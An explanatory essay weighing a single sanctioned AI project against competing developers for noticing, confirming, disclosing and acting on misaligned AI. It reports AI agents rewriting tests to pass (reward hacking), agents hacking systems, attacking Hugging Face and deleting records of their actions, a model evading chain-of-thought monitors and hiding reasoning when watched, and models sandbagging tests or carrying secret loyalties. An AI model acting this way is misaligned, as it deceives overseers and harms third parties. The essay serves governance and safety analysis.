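# One Sanctioned AI Developer or Many Rivals: Which Is Better at Catching Misaligned AI

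## What it means to catch misalignment, and the arrangements compared

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or acts in ways that its developers and users did not intend. Nobody has a dependable way of preventing this in the most capable systems, so it is important to catch misalignment, which means finding the fault and dealing with it before it does serious harm. Several competing companies now train such systems. Some researchers would prefer a single authorised project, because a developer without competitors can stop and investigate without falling behind. Others think several developers are more likely to find a fault, because each employs its own experts and stands to gain from exposing a competitor's mistake.

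### Misalignment, small and large

A programmer asks an AI coding assistant to fix a program that fails its automated tests. The assistant cannot find the error, so it rewrites the tests until the program passes and reports that the job is done. Training had rewarded the model for passing tests, and changing the tests is one way to pass them. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is mostly a nuisance, and a programmer who reads the changes will usually spot it.

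A far more serious case came in July 2026. Roughly 700 OpenAI agents, which are models set to carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, who called it a "significant security incident during evaluation of our models". The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reports that the agents had already hacked OpenAI's internal systems to cheat on tests or get wider internet access, and that some tried to delete or alter the records of what they had done. OpenAI stated that no human had directed these actions. Where the agents were cheating on tests, the fault resembles the coding assistant's, since they pursued a good result by a route nobody had intended, but they were capable of much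 more along the way.

Both cases left traces that somebody could find, but a more capable model might leave fewer. Training penalises the bad behaviour that graders see and does little about what they miss, so a model that can tell a test from ordinary use could pass every test and act differently afterwards. It could do this without malice, because behaving well in tests would preserve any aim that its developers would train away if they found it.

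Developers have a partial remedy in software that checks a model's chain of thought, the notes in which it works through a problem before answering, for signs of trouble. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when researchers had told it to try. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The AI publication Transformer reported that Astra seems more likely to hide incriminating reasoning when it suspects that someone is watching. According to Transformer, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models independently, also found that Astra can solve, without writing anything down, math problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. A model can therefore behave better on average while becoming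 harder to check, and a clean test result is weaker evidence about a model like Astra than about its predecessors.

### Four steps, and who can take them

Catching a misaligned model takes four steps. Someone has to notice that something is wrong. Someone has to confirm that the behaviour is real and that the model caused it, rather than a software bug or a human intruder. They have to disclose it to the people who need to know, who may be managers, other developers, a regulator or the public. Then someone with the power to pause training, or to restrict, retrain or withdraw the model, has to do so before serious harm follows.

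Different people may take different steps in catching a misaligned AI. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the victim, noticed an intrusion by AI agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how software for spotting unusual activity flagged the intrusion, and how the company then used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and published its account on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI confirmed five days later that its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

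| | Notice | Confirm | Disclose | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | See training runs, logs and test results before anyone else | Can repeat the behaviour and study the model from inside | Can tell managers; telling outsiders may cost them their jobs | Can pause, retrain or withdraw the model, if their leaders agree |
| Rival developer | Sees the public product, or finds the same fault in its own model | Has the expertise, rarely the access | Free to publish, and may profit from it | Can fix its own models only |
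| Outside evaluator | Sees what the developer's access terms allow | Can repeat a test independently | Depends on the contract | Can advise |
| Government | Relies on reports, or on its own testing body | Can demand records where the law allows | Can warn the public, or keep the matter secret | Can order a halt where the law allows |
| User or victim | Sees odd behaviour or damage | Usually lacks the model and its logs | Free to complain in public | Can stop using the model or block it |

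How much an outside evaluator notices depends heavily on access. A team given a finished model for a week sees far less than an embedded evaluator, an outsider with ongoing, employee-like access to the developer.

Under any arrangement, the developer's own staff matter most at the start, because the technical teams who work directly with a model will know of a danger first. Hastings-Woodhouse makes this point about technical teams in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a design for a project controlled by the US government. She wants the news to reach somebody who can stop the work, so she would have the teams report at regular intervals, after every set increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), and whenever a model showed any of a list of abilities. For comparison, she notes that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every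 doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Under her design, a worried engineer could report anonymously through a representative, and both staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause.

Hastings-Woodhouse cites as a precedent CRITIC, a US government system for urgent intelligence that dates from 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. This is encouraging about how fast a warning can travel once sent, but it is weak evidence about whether an engineer on a prized national project would send one.

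Private companies have trouble at the same points. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and they could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came near a danger line, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. These are failures to disclose and act, and they can happen even at a company that is very good at noticing misalignment.

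### The range of arrangements

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. Developers start with pre-training, usually the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict data. They then fine-tune the model, training it further on much less data so that it follows instructions or does a particular job.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, concerns the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work. Hadshar and Davidson call development centralised when only one project does pre-training. Heavy regulation does not count, even if a public body has to approve every new training run, because several organisations still have frontier models and know how to make them. Hadshar and Davidson care about this distinction mainly because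 sole control of AGI would concentrate power, but it also matters for catching misalignment. Regulated rivals still have their own experts and their own reasons to expose malpractice elsewhere. If the rivals merged, many of those experts would end up working for the organisation they would have to expose.

Unregulated rivals are at one end of the range. Each developer decides for itself how much to test, which outsiders to give access and what to publish. Competition may push developers into racing, where they cut safety work or shorten delays for fear that a competitor will get ahead. It may also start a race to the top, where they match each other's safety practices, perhaps because customers want safer products and can tell which ones are safer.

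Under common rules, the same rivals must each meet some minimum standard of testing, reporting or inspection. The rules could go as far as requiring a central body's approval before anyone trains a significantly more capable model. The United States is still near the permissive end of this range. Companies there police themselves under a White House accord of September 2026 (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026), though six have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

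A market with many AI companies could still depend on a single pre-training project. Hadshar and Davidson suggest this design as a way to limit the project's power. The project would do only pre-training and safety testing, and would have to share models close to its best with many companies, which would fine-tune and sell them. Staff at all those companies would handle the model and might notice something odd. But because every company would start from the same model, a fault from pre-training could turn up in every product. That would be a correlated failure, in which the same fault or blind spot appears in several developers' models or tests at once. The project could also stop sharing more easily than rivals could stop selling access, since its sharing would rest on policy, while rivals need the business.

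One national project would bring frontier development under a single government, though this need not involve nationalising any company. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a US president might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to accept defence contracts, to tie up so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. It is disputed whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. With no domestic rivals left, only inspectors whom the project admits or people inside it could contradict it. The second option requires internal pluralism, which means having separate teams, methods or authorities within the project that can check and contradict each other. Hastings-Woodhouse would give each line of safety research its own team, on the grounds that nobody yet knows which will work.

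The arrangement at the far end is a single international project that several governments sponsor and oversee, while forbidding frontier training outside it. Unlike in a national project, each government then has a reason to watch the others.

An arrangement's place on this range is only a limited guide to how well it would work. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively think centralisation would do more harm than good, but they think the difference between good and bad versions of either kind is much larger than the difference between one project and several.

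Since 2023 people have made proposals all along the range, often under borrowed names. Miles Brundage, who sketches his own version of a "CERN for AI" in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, warns that this label and "Manhattan Project for AI" could each refer to quite different designs. The other main proposals are these:

- In July 2023 *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested a joint AI Safety Project, which would give researchers from many places exceptional computing power and access to models for work on safety.
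- *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, from October 2023, called for one secure facility to be the only institution in the world with permission to do advanced AI research above a set capability level.
- *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considered an international megaproject on the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory, and thought safety and security might be easier to ensure there than among scattered developers.
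- The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024 to reach AGI first.
- The Centre for Future Generations designed a European CERN for AI that would do public, foundational research for private companies to build on.
- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejected the race altogether and proposed that a coalition under American and Chinese leadership limit the scale of training and halt progress towards superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans.
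- Will MacAskill, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), tentatively favoured a US-led coalition modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation.
- OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules in June 2026, in the same week as a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, as Khan recounts in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).
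- That same month Adam Thierer argued against government control or ownership of any kind, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- The journalist Spencer Ackerman took the opposite side in October, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026).

### Who builds frontier AI in December 2026

No single project exists, either within a country or between countries. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that a handful of companies and laboratories build the most powerful systems, and that the exact number depends on how far behind the leader a developer can be and still count. The Future of Life Institute lists nine developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which are American or American-owned; Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek in China; and Mistral in France. Epoch AI also lists ByteDance,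 MiniMax and Moonshot among the most notable Chinese developers. The number of Chinese developers keeps growing. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Meituan, best known for food delivery, said it had trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese-made processors.

On an Epoch AI measure that combines many tests, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has also ended up in the United States, compared with about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Merging all the American companies would therefore end competition among the strongest developers, but the merged project would still have several competitors in China, most likely less than a year behind. Open-weight models,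 which anyone can download, study and modify, would also remain. Epoch AI estimates that the best of these have lagged the best closed models by about four months since January 2026.

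## The case for a single developer

A lead of four to seven months leaves a developer little time to find out why a model has misbehaved. This is the main reason some people want a single project to do all frontier pre-training. They mostly worry that, after an engineer notices something odd, a company may not investigate it properly if doing so would take until spring and a competitor will release its next model in January.

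### Time to investigate

Suppose a new model passes its safety tests, but in 3 of 1,000 practice tasks it deletes a log file for no obvious reason. The cause could be a software bug or a harmless habit from training. The deletions could also be the only visible part of an attempt to avoid monitoring. To find out, engineers would have to run the tasks thousands more times, vary the instructions, and perhaps retrain a copy of the model without the training exercise they suspect. This work could take weeks and still not identify the cause.

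Such delays are hard to avoid with today's tests. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, point out that rewording a test's prompts can change the results significantly, and that nobody can anticipate every situation in which a model might do harm. A single result, whether alarming or reassuring, therefore proves little. The engineers need to repeat the work, preferably with people who weren't involved the first time.

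A company with competitors loses customers every week it spends investigating a weak warning, and it may lose its place at the frontier. Most weak warnings are probably harmless, so a manager who ignores them will usually be right and will release the model on time. The head of a single project faces the same odds but loses much less by delaying. She can hold back the release, ask a second team to repeat the experiment and, if the answer is still unclear, stop training for months. The public would wait longer for a useful model, but nobody would overtake the project in the meantime.

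Even a company with good intentions faces this problem. If the most careful developer stops alone, a less careful one takes the lead, so the careful developer's leaders may reasonably conclude that they'd do more good by continuing. Some of the companies that have weakened their pledges to pause now make those pledges depend on what competitors do, which suggests that they reason this way.

### Pooling researchers, computing power and records

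A single project could also pool evidence and resources that companies now keep separate. If three developers each saw one unexplained log deletion, each might dismiss it as a glitch, but an organisation with all three records would be more likely to suspect a common cause. The project could also put safety researchers who now work for competitors on the same problem, and give them computing power that the companies would otherwise use to keep up with each other. *Taking control* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, makes a version of this argument, proposing one global project that would hire talented researchers from around the world to study how to control very powerful AI, while a worldwide cap on computing power kept everyone else from competing.

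Pooling resources is a weaker argument for a monopoly than the argument from time, because much of the pooling can happen without one. Companies could share incident records and remain competitors. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries other than the United States and China combine their computing power, researchers and specialised data to build their own frontier AI, which would add a developer. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from those countries or work in them. A single project under one government might struggle to attract all of these people.

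Secrecy could also prevent some of the pooling. Under the 2023 plan for a *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, scientists would work in separate compartments to prevent leaks. The project might then have records of all three log deletions while no single researcher knew about more than one.

### One decision to stop

If a training method that every developer uses causes a fault, they all have to stop using it. Among rivals, this means persuading several sets of executives, some of whom will doubt the evidence or see a chance to gain an advantage by continuing, whereas a single project can stop with one order. Supporters add that each extra developer increases the chance that somebody will train a dangerous model.

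How long the stop could last depends on who remains outside the project. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. An American project could therefore stop for months without losing its lead, but an open-ended stop would need something close to a worldwide ban.

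People can also support a single system for halting AI development without wanting only one developer. MIRI's *Summary* of its work on AI governance favours "Off Switch and Halt", in which humanity first gives itself the ability to shut AI down. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* would give every participating country, and an international body that controls computing resources, significant means of halting dangerous development anywhere. Neither plan requires one organisation to do all the training, but a monopoly would have the advantage that the people who order a halt also run the training, so they don't have to find or coerce anyone.

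### MacAskill's short-term monopoly

Will MacAskill gave the most concrete recent version of the case in his note for Forethought in January 2026. He wants an international project to have at least a short-term monopoly on developing AGI, for three reasons:

- The developer would have breathing space during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. MacAskill thinks it could matter a great deal if the developer were able to stop, even for only a few months at once.
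- The developer could speed up uses of AI that have less economic or military value, and ban some particularly dangerous uses outright.
- The developer would find it easier to secure the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The breathing space is most directly relevant to catching misalignment. The other two would limit the damage from a fault that everyone had missed. A model with fewer dangerous jobs can do less harm, and an order to withdraw a model works only if nobody else has a copy.

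The project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to get far enough ahead to slow down safely. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but he would "gladly trade earlier-AGI" for more control over its development, including the ability to stop and start. This is a gamble, because researchers would have less time to prepare before the most dangerous period in exchange for more time during it, which is worthwhile only if the project's leaders actually pause.

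His monopoly would also be incomplete. Under his draft treaty, member countries could train models with more than 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training) if the project approved and could verify that they weren't giving the model the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. The project could also hire more than one company to do its own development. Another note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues for limiting only the most dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to do AI research, though its author is unsure whether this is technically feasible.

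MacAskill calls his support tentative, and none of his three reasons for a monopoly is that it would be better at noticing faults. His main hesitations about choosing the arrangement over well-regulated private development are that it would be so unusual, that bureaucracy might lead to worse decisions, and that power would become concentrated. He also lists reduced innovation as a drawback of centralising, and warns that an international project could be more bureaucratic than a purely American one, and that incompetence might even lead to an AI takeover. Forethought describes the series as work in progress and says it doesn't plan to pursue this line of research further.

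### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, is much stricter. They argue that auditing a finished model may come too late, because an advanced system might improve rapidly during training, so they want constant oversight and the means to abort a training run. Their consortium would begin with the largest models of the time, such as those at GPT-4's level, and look for designs that researchers could understand and keep within known limits. It would first try to match existing abilities with a provably safe system before slowly extending them. If it couldn't prove safety, it would "stop building and wait for new evidence and breakthroughs".

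Under the proposal, nobody outside the consortium could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of MacAskill's figure. That limit is now out of date. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times as much, and anyone can download either model. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis expected to lower the threshold as algorithms improved, which would now mean banning the training of models much weaker than those already available. They set aside the question of whether governments would agree to the proposal.

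A year later Miotti was the lead author of *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from ControlAI, the campaign group he directs. According to its executive summary, new laws and institutions would first prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep the restrictions from collapsing under rivalry between states. Only after both steps would humanity develop the science for transformative AI under human control. One early reader saw the core idea as a kind of Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors, and suggested that its organisation, GUARD, might sell shares and subscriptions. But the 20-year ban would also bind a sanctioned project, so the plan is closer to a halt than to MacAskill's monopoly.

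Other proposals combine the two ideas. Scholefield and colleagues describe one under which only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP would be prohibited outright. The prohibition would apply to the laboratory too, on the view that even a sole developer needs a limit it can't choose to exceed.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

The companies might also arrive at a single project by giving way to one another. OpenAI promised to do this in its 2018 charter because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but it suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even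 chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

The promise was remarkable for a company to make, but it left OpenAI a lot of discretion. OpenAI didn't say who would decide whether another project was safety-conscious, or who would estimate its chances of success. The promise also didn't bind anyone else, so the remaining companies could have kept racing even if OpenAI had stopped.

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that made no mention of stepping aside (Euronews, 2026). *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) instead offers the weaker expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. Altman also promises to resist the concentration of power in a few hands, which is hard to reconcile with helping one project win.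 The old charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, when OpenAI (2026) said in its public policy agenda that the new principles guide its work. OpenAI may not have formally withdrawn the promise, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

### Those who would sanction no developer yet

Scher and colleagues agree with much of the case for a single project. They think racing is dangerous, that a pause must cover every country, and that governments can enforce limits by tracking AI chips. They would also forbid training above 10^24 FLOP, the same limit as in the MAGIC plan, but they would apply the ban to everyone because they believe that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and that giving the work to a single organisation wouldn't change this.

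The disagreement is partly about how long a pause needs to be. MacAskill hopes for pauses of a few months in otherwise continuing development, whereas Scher and colleagues want preparations for a halt that might last decades, and fear that even five years might be too short. A short pause might achieve more if AI systems did the safety research, but Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem and that more capable ones may be misaligned. They also want to stop well before the danger appears, because researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities, and a project that waits for the first serious warning may already have trained a dangerous model.

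A supporter of the single project can reply that some faults appear only in capable models. OpenAI learned by testing GPT-6 Astra that the model could evade monitors, and it might not have learned this from a much weaker one. So a halt would give researchers more time but less evidence to study. Which matters more depends on how much anyone can learn from a dangerous model before it does harm, and neither side can estimate that with much confidence.

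Some people would begin with a halt and might later allow a single developer. David Wood, in a 2024 post on his blog dw2, would keep the option of authorising one developer if the science goes well. He gives the usual argument against a long halt, which is that the means of building superintelligence will spread until some rogue group succeeds, so a carefully chosen team should get there first. He would still halt first because even a careful team could lose control. Scher and colleagues include a globally monitored project that proceeds with due caution among the possible conditions for ending their halt. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would prevent the development of AGI and superintelligence and build powerful AI tools instead.

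### Who would look for faults?

An obvious objection to the single project is that nobody would be pressing it to look for faults in its models. A company with rivals knows that competitors and customers are examining its models, and that it will look foolish if they find a fault first. A monopolist's customers have nowhere else to go, and there may be far fewer of them. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis themselves cite Anthropic's chief executive as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of the things it can do. Their secure facility would be cut off from the internet, so its models would not have that many users.

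Supporters of a single developer can answer that the market rewards a company for finding faults its customers would mind, such as wrong answers and broken code. A model that behaves well for customers while hiding its aims produces no complaints, and a company that discovers the deception has to delay a product its customers like. Competition may therefore discourage companies from looking for hidden aims, which is the search that matters most. This is a good reply, but it shows only that rivals have mixed incentives. A monopolist also has reasons not to look, including the money it has already spent and the embarrassment of telling its governments that the project has gone wrong.

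A better reply is to require the project to show that its AI is safe. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety" instead of governments having to prove danger. Under that rule, a project that looked for faults carelessly would not be allowed to continue. But if every frontier expert works for the project, whoever judges the evidence will depend on the project's own staff.

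In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis concede part of the objection. They accept that a diversity of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would somewhat weaken security and control. But staff would have to sign non-disclosure agreements, with prison as a possible penalty, and non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar work after they left. A scientist who thought her managers had missed something could not safely tell outsiders or move to another laboratory to prove it.

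## The case for many rival developers

Suppose a scientist at an AI company suspects that its new model deletes log files to avoid monitoring, but her managers call it a harmless bug. If several companies train frontier models, she can resign, join a competitor and look for the same behaviour there. Her new colleagues will know enough to judge whether she is right, and they have no reason to protect her old managers. Even a careful single project would lack this outside check and might find it very hard to replace.

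### Four ways rivals could catch a fault

Few people can tell whether a developer's account of its own model is true. If a company blames a strange result on a bug, a journalist or civil servant usually has to take its word for it, but an engineer who has trained a similar model may know that the explanation doesn't fit. When there are several developers, some of the engineers with that experience work for the company's rivals.

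Rivals may also train and test their models differently. If a company checks its model only by reading its chain of thought, it will miss any intentions the model leaves out of it. A competitor that examines its models' internal computations might catch the same behaviour, and could publish the method for everyone to use. Having more developers also makes it more likely that one of them finds a safe way to build AI, though also that one builds something dangerous.

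A single project could fund both methods, but whoever controls the budget may back only one. In the LessWrong discussion of Hadshar and Davidson's note for Forethought, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth compared this with nuclear fusion. He said researchers on many fusion projects were learning quickly in the 1960s, until supporters of one design, the tokamak, argued for building a single big one instead of many small research devices. They won most of the government funding for about half a century, and Wentworth thinks that far better designs probably went undiscovered. Another reader replied that fusion was too hard before magnets and other materials improved, and that this may be why the field centralised. The example is only suggestive, because nobody has found a better design.

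Competitors also gain from exposing each other's faults. A company that shows that a rival's coding assistant cheats on tests may win the rival's customers. Hadshar and Davidson think competition could give developers reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research to look more responsible. The incentive to expose a fault is weakest when every company shares it, because a company that points it out in a rival's model invites questions about its own.

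The scientist's freedom to leave helps even if she stays. She risks less by speaking up if she can find similar work elsewhere, and managers who know this have more reason to listen. Anthropic was founded by people who had left OpenAI. A departing employee can't take confidential records with her, and a non-disparagement agreement like Meta's might stop her from saying much in public. But she could still repeat her experiment on her new employer's model.

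All this helps people notice, confirm and disclose a fault, but it does much less to make anyone act on it, because a company can't switch off its competitor's model.

### Loyalties hidden on purpose

Outside experts matter even more if someone inside the developer created the fault deliberately. Hadshar and Davidson worry about "secret loyalties", meaning undetected biases in an AI system towards the interests of its developers or some other small group. For example, a model might give government officials advice that subtly favours the chief executive of the company that trained it.

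Such a model isn't misaligned in the usual sense, since somebody at the developer intended what it does. But it would be hard to catch for the same reasons as a misaligned one. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden, draws a close analogy between such a model and one that learns strategic deception by accident. Either would appear to serve its users while working towards something else.

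Forethought thinks it would currently be very difficult to build secret loyalties into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because it would take a lot of technical work. That protection would weaken once AI systems do most AI research. An executive with sole control of those systems could order them to do the work, with few human staff around to see it. The resulting model could pass its loyalties on to the successors it helps to train. It could also deliberately do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

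To find a hidden loyalty, auditors might need access to the model's internals and training data, as well as AI tools as good as the developer's. Forethought warns that if one project were far ahead of everyone else, nobody outside it would have the expertise to audit its models. Hidden loyalties are a better argument for rivals than accidental faults are. The head of a single project has some reason to want her own teams to find an accidental fault, since it might harm her too, but no such reason to want them to find a loyalty she ordered.

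Even so, rivals would be imperfect protection. Hadshar and Davidson note that fierce competition could give a chief executive an excuse to move fast without proper checks, which would make it easier to install a hidden loyalty in an AI. A company is also unlikely to show its training data to a competitor. The competitor would also have to be close behind to understand the leader's AI. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research. A company four months behind might then be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT, and its experts might no longer understand the AI they were examining.

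### Hadshar and Davidson's verdict

Hadshar and Davidson discuss hidden loyalties as part of a wider comparison in their note for Forethought, published in December 2024 and updated in March 2025. They expect a single Western project to reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and governments could restrain separate companies through regulation.

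They find it unclear how merging would affect the race with China. Combining American computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause, but China might combine its resources in response. A government that had merged its companies to beat China might also find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment.

They are also unsure how centralizing would affect security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it might attract more serious attacks. A large enough project could also have so many staff and buildings that thieves would have more ways in. One LessWrong reader thought this assessment was too generous to separate companies, because their overall security would be only as good as that of the weakest company.

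Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that centralising would concentrate power. A single project could accept limits on what it may do and promise to be open about its models' abilities and risks. But they say such checks, like a promise to share its models, would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". They ask what would stop the project from ignoring the checks once it had become hugely powerful, and they haven't seen a plan that seems nearly robust enough. Checks meant to catch misalignment have the same problem. A project could admit inspectors at first and bar them later, when its models were more dangerous and the findings more embarrassing. Competing companies can also break their safety promises, and several have, but none of them can dismiss the experts who work for its rivals.

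Their best guess is that centralising is probably harmful on balance because it would concentrate power. They describe their work as a rough research note, say that the overall effect is very unclear, and argue that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. They also list ways they might be wrong. For example, regulation may fail to restrain rival companies, China may not speed up as much as they expect, or somebody may design a single project with robust checks.

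The verdict also depends on how likely misalignment is to cause a catastrophe. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimate, and they accept that AI takeover might turn out to be a greater danger than concentrated power. As one reader pointed out, it matters which humans control the AI only if humans control it at all. Someone who thinks misalignment is the greater danger could therefore accept everything Hadshar and Davidson say about power and still want a single project, provided it would be better at catching misalignment. For that person, Hadshar and Davidson's most important assumption is that governments can use regulation to prevent the worst racing between developers, but American companies still largely police themselves.

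### Power and bad news

Concentrated power could also make misalignment harder to catch. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, compares a dominant AGI project to Tolkien's ring, which corrupts whoever uses it. He thinks power corrupts mainly by insulating people from social pressure. The powerful no longer need anyone's approval, and others stop telling them unwelcome things, so their view of the world can become distorted. An engineer with doubts about a model might well keep quiet if the head of the only project could end her career.

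Cotton-Barratt argues that with three such projects, two could punish the third if it behaved badly. Customers would also have more bargaining power, and could demand strong evidence that a model was safe and not secretly loyal to its developer. He still worries that a few projects might collude.

Cotton-Barratt made *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* deliberately one-sided, and he later wrote that he would now mostly point people to more substantive research. One reader objected that OpenAI had acted against its own charter and no other centre of power had reined it in. This is a fair objection to the idea that rivals will punish each other, but rivals could still be useful for noticing faults that go unpunished.

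OpenAI's leaders also defend competition. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". OpenAI could lose its independence under a single project, so its support for competition isn't strong evidence. Altman and Brockman also propose shared safety standards, which suggests they don't expect competition to be enough.

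### The race to the top

Competition might also make each company better at looking for faults in its own models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has long called this idea a race to the top. As he explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), it means showing that a responsible practice is possible, then relying on something like market pressure to spread it. He doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

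Amodei's main example is hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. When one of them accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to "tell the companies you turned down" that this practice was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen the same happen with customers and the media.

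If a company loses three good engineers to a rival that lets safety researchers delay a release, it has a reason to copy that practice, even if its executives don't care about safety. A single project would face much less of this pressure, because its engineers would have no other frontier developer to join. However, job candidates can reward only what they can see. They may know that a company publishes its test results, but not whether it ran the tests well. Amodei's account is also one executive's recollection, and it presents his company favorably.

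There is some independent evidence that practices spread between developers. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised stricter safeguards once its models reached certain capability levels. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research institute GovAI, that eleven other companies had done so by March 2026. Anthropic was first, though some of the others might have adopted such policies anyway.

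Anthropic had also hoped that when a model reached one of these levels, companies and governments would agree that the danger was real. It admits that this mostly didn't happen, because the tests were too ambiguous to show whether a model had reached a level. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and those results were ambiguous too. A dozen companies can therefore adopt similar policies without any of them being able to confirm a danger.

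### Hidden faults and copied shortcuts

The best objection is that competition also gives companies reasons to hide their faults and copy each other's shortcuts. A company that admits its model deletes logs gives its rivals material for their advertising. If a company skips a month of testing and nothing visibly goes wrong, its rivals will be tempted to skip it too.

Anthropic's policy shows how this can affect even a company that wants to lead on safety. Williams and Freund explain that the old version gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a new level, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. One of its executives said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid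 slowing development*. Williams and Freund fear other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

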